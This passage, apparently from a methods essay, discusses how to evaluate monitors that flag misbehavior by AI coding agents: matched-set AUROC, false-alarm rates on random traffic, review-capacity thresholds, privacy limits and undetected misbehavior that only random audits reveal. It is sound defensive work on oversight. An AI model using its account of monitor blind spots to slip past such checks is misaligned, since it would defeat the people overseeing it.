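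### Reporting two numbers

No single score can cover all of this, so evaluators should report at least two. The within-pair AUROC on a matched set shows whether the monitor can tell misbehavior from similar honest work. The share of randomly sampled traffic that the monitor wrongly flags at the threshold the company will use shows how much work the monitor will create.

Combining these into one AUROC, by comparing staged attacks with random traffic, would bring back the artifacts that matching removed.

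Evaluators should also use the traffic sample to set the threshold. Suppose a company has 50,000 sessions a day and can investigate 200 alarms. It should set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.4% of the random sample, then compare how much of the staged misbehavior each monitor catches. A monitor with an excellent within-pair AUROC may catch very little at that threshold. Artifacts in the staged attacks could still inflate the catch rate, and a low within-pair AUROC would be a warning of that.

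People can measure a monitor's false alarms on ordinary sessions by reviewing only the sessions it flags, so they don't have to label thousands. If the monitor flags 40 of 5,000 random sessions, reviewers have 40 transcripts to read. Even with no review, the company knows that false alarms occur in no more than 0.8% of the sample (the 95% interval for the alarm rate is about 0.6% to 1.1%). Running the monitor 5,000 times may cost more than the review, but a company that plans to use it on all its traffic will have to pay for that anyway.

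Privacy is a harder problem, because real sessions contain customers' code, passwords and personal messages. A company may be unable to show them to outside evaluators, or even to its own reviewers. It could run the monitor inside its own systems and publish only the number of sessions and alarms. The transcripts would stay private, but outsiders would have to trust the count. With a public collection such as SWE-chat, anyone can check the result, but the monitor is tested on traffic that isn't the company's own. Using both would show how much the false-alarm rate depends on the source of the sessions.

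The random sample will also contain misbehavior that nobody has labeled. This hardly affects the measured false-alarm rate when misbehavior is rare. If 0.1% of sessions contain it and the company wrongly treats all of them as benign, the measured rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. That doesn't matter for a monitor with a rate near 2%, but it could more than double the result for one with a target of 0.09%, so people would have to check the alarms.

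Unlabeled misbehavior does far more damage to estimates of what the monitor misses. *Application of a Quantitative POCT-FIT Based on Near-Infrared Fluorescence Immunochromatography*, a 2026 study of bowel cancer screening, describes the same problem. Only people with a positive test or a high-risk questionnaire had a colonoscopy, so the researchers couldn't know how many cancers the test and questionnaire had both missed, and they say they may have overestimated the test's sensitivity. A company that reviews only its monitor's alarms will likewise never find the misbehavior its monitor missed. It also needs to review a random sample of sessions without alarms, and to keep using staged attacks for kinds of misbehavior too rare to appear in that sample.
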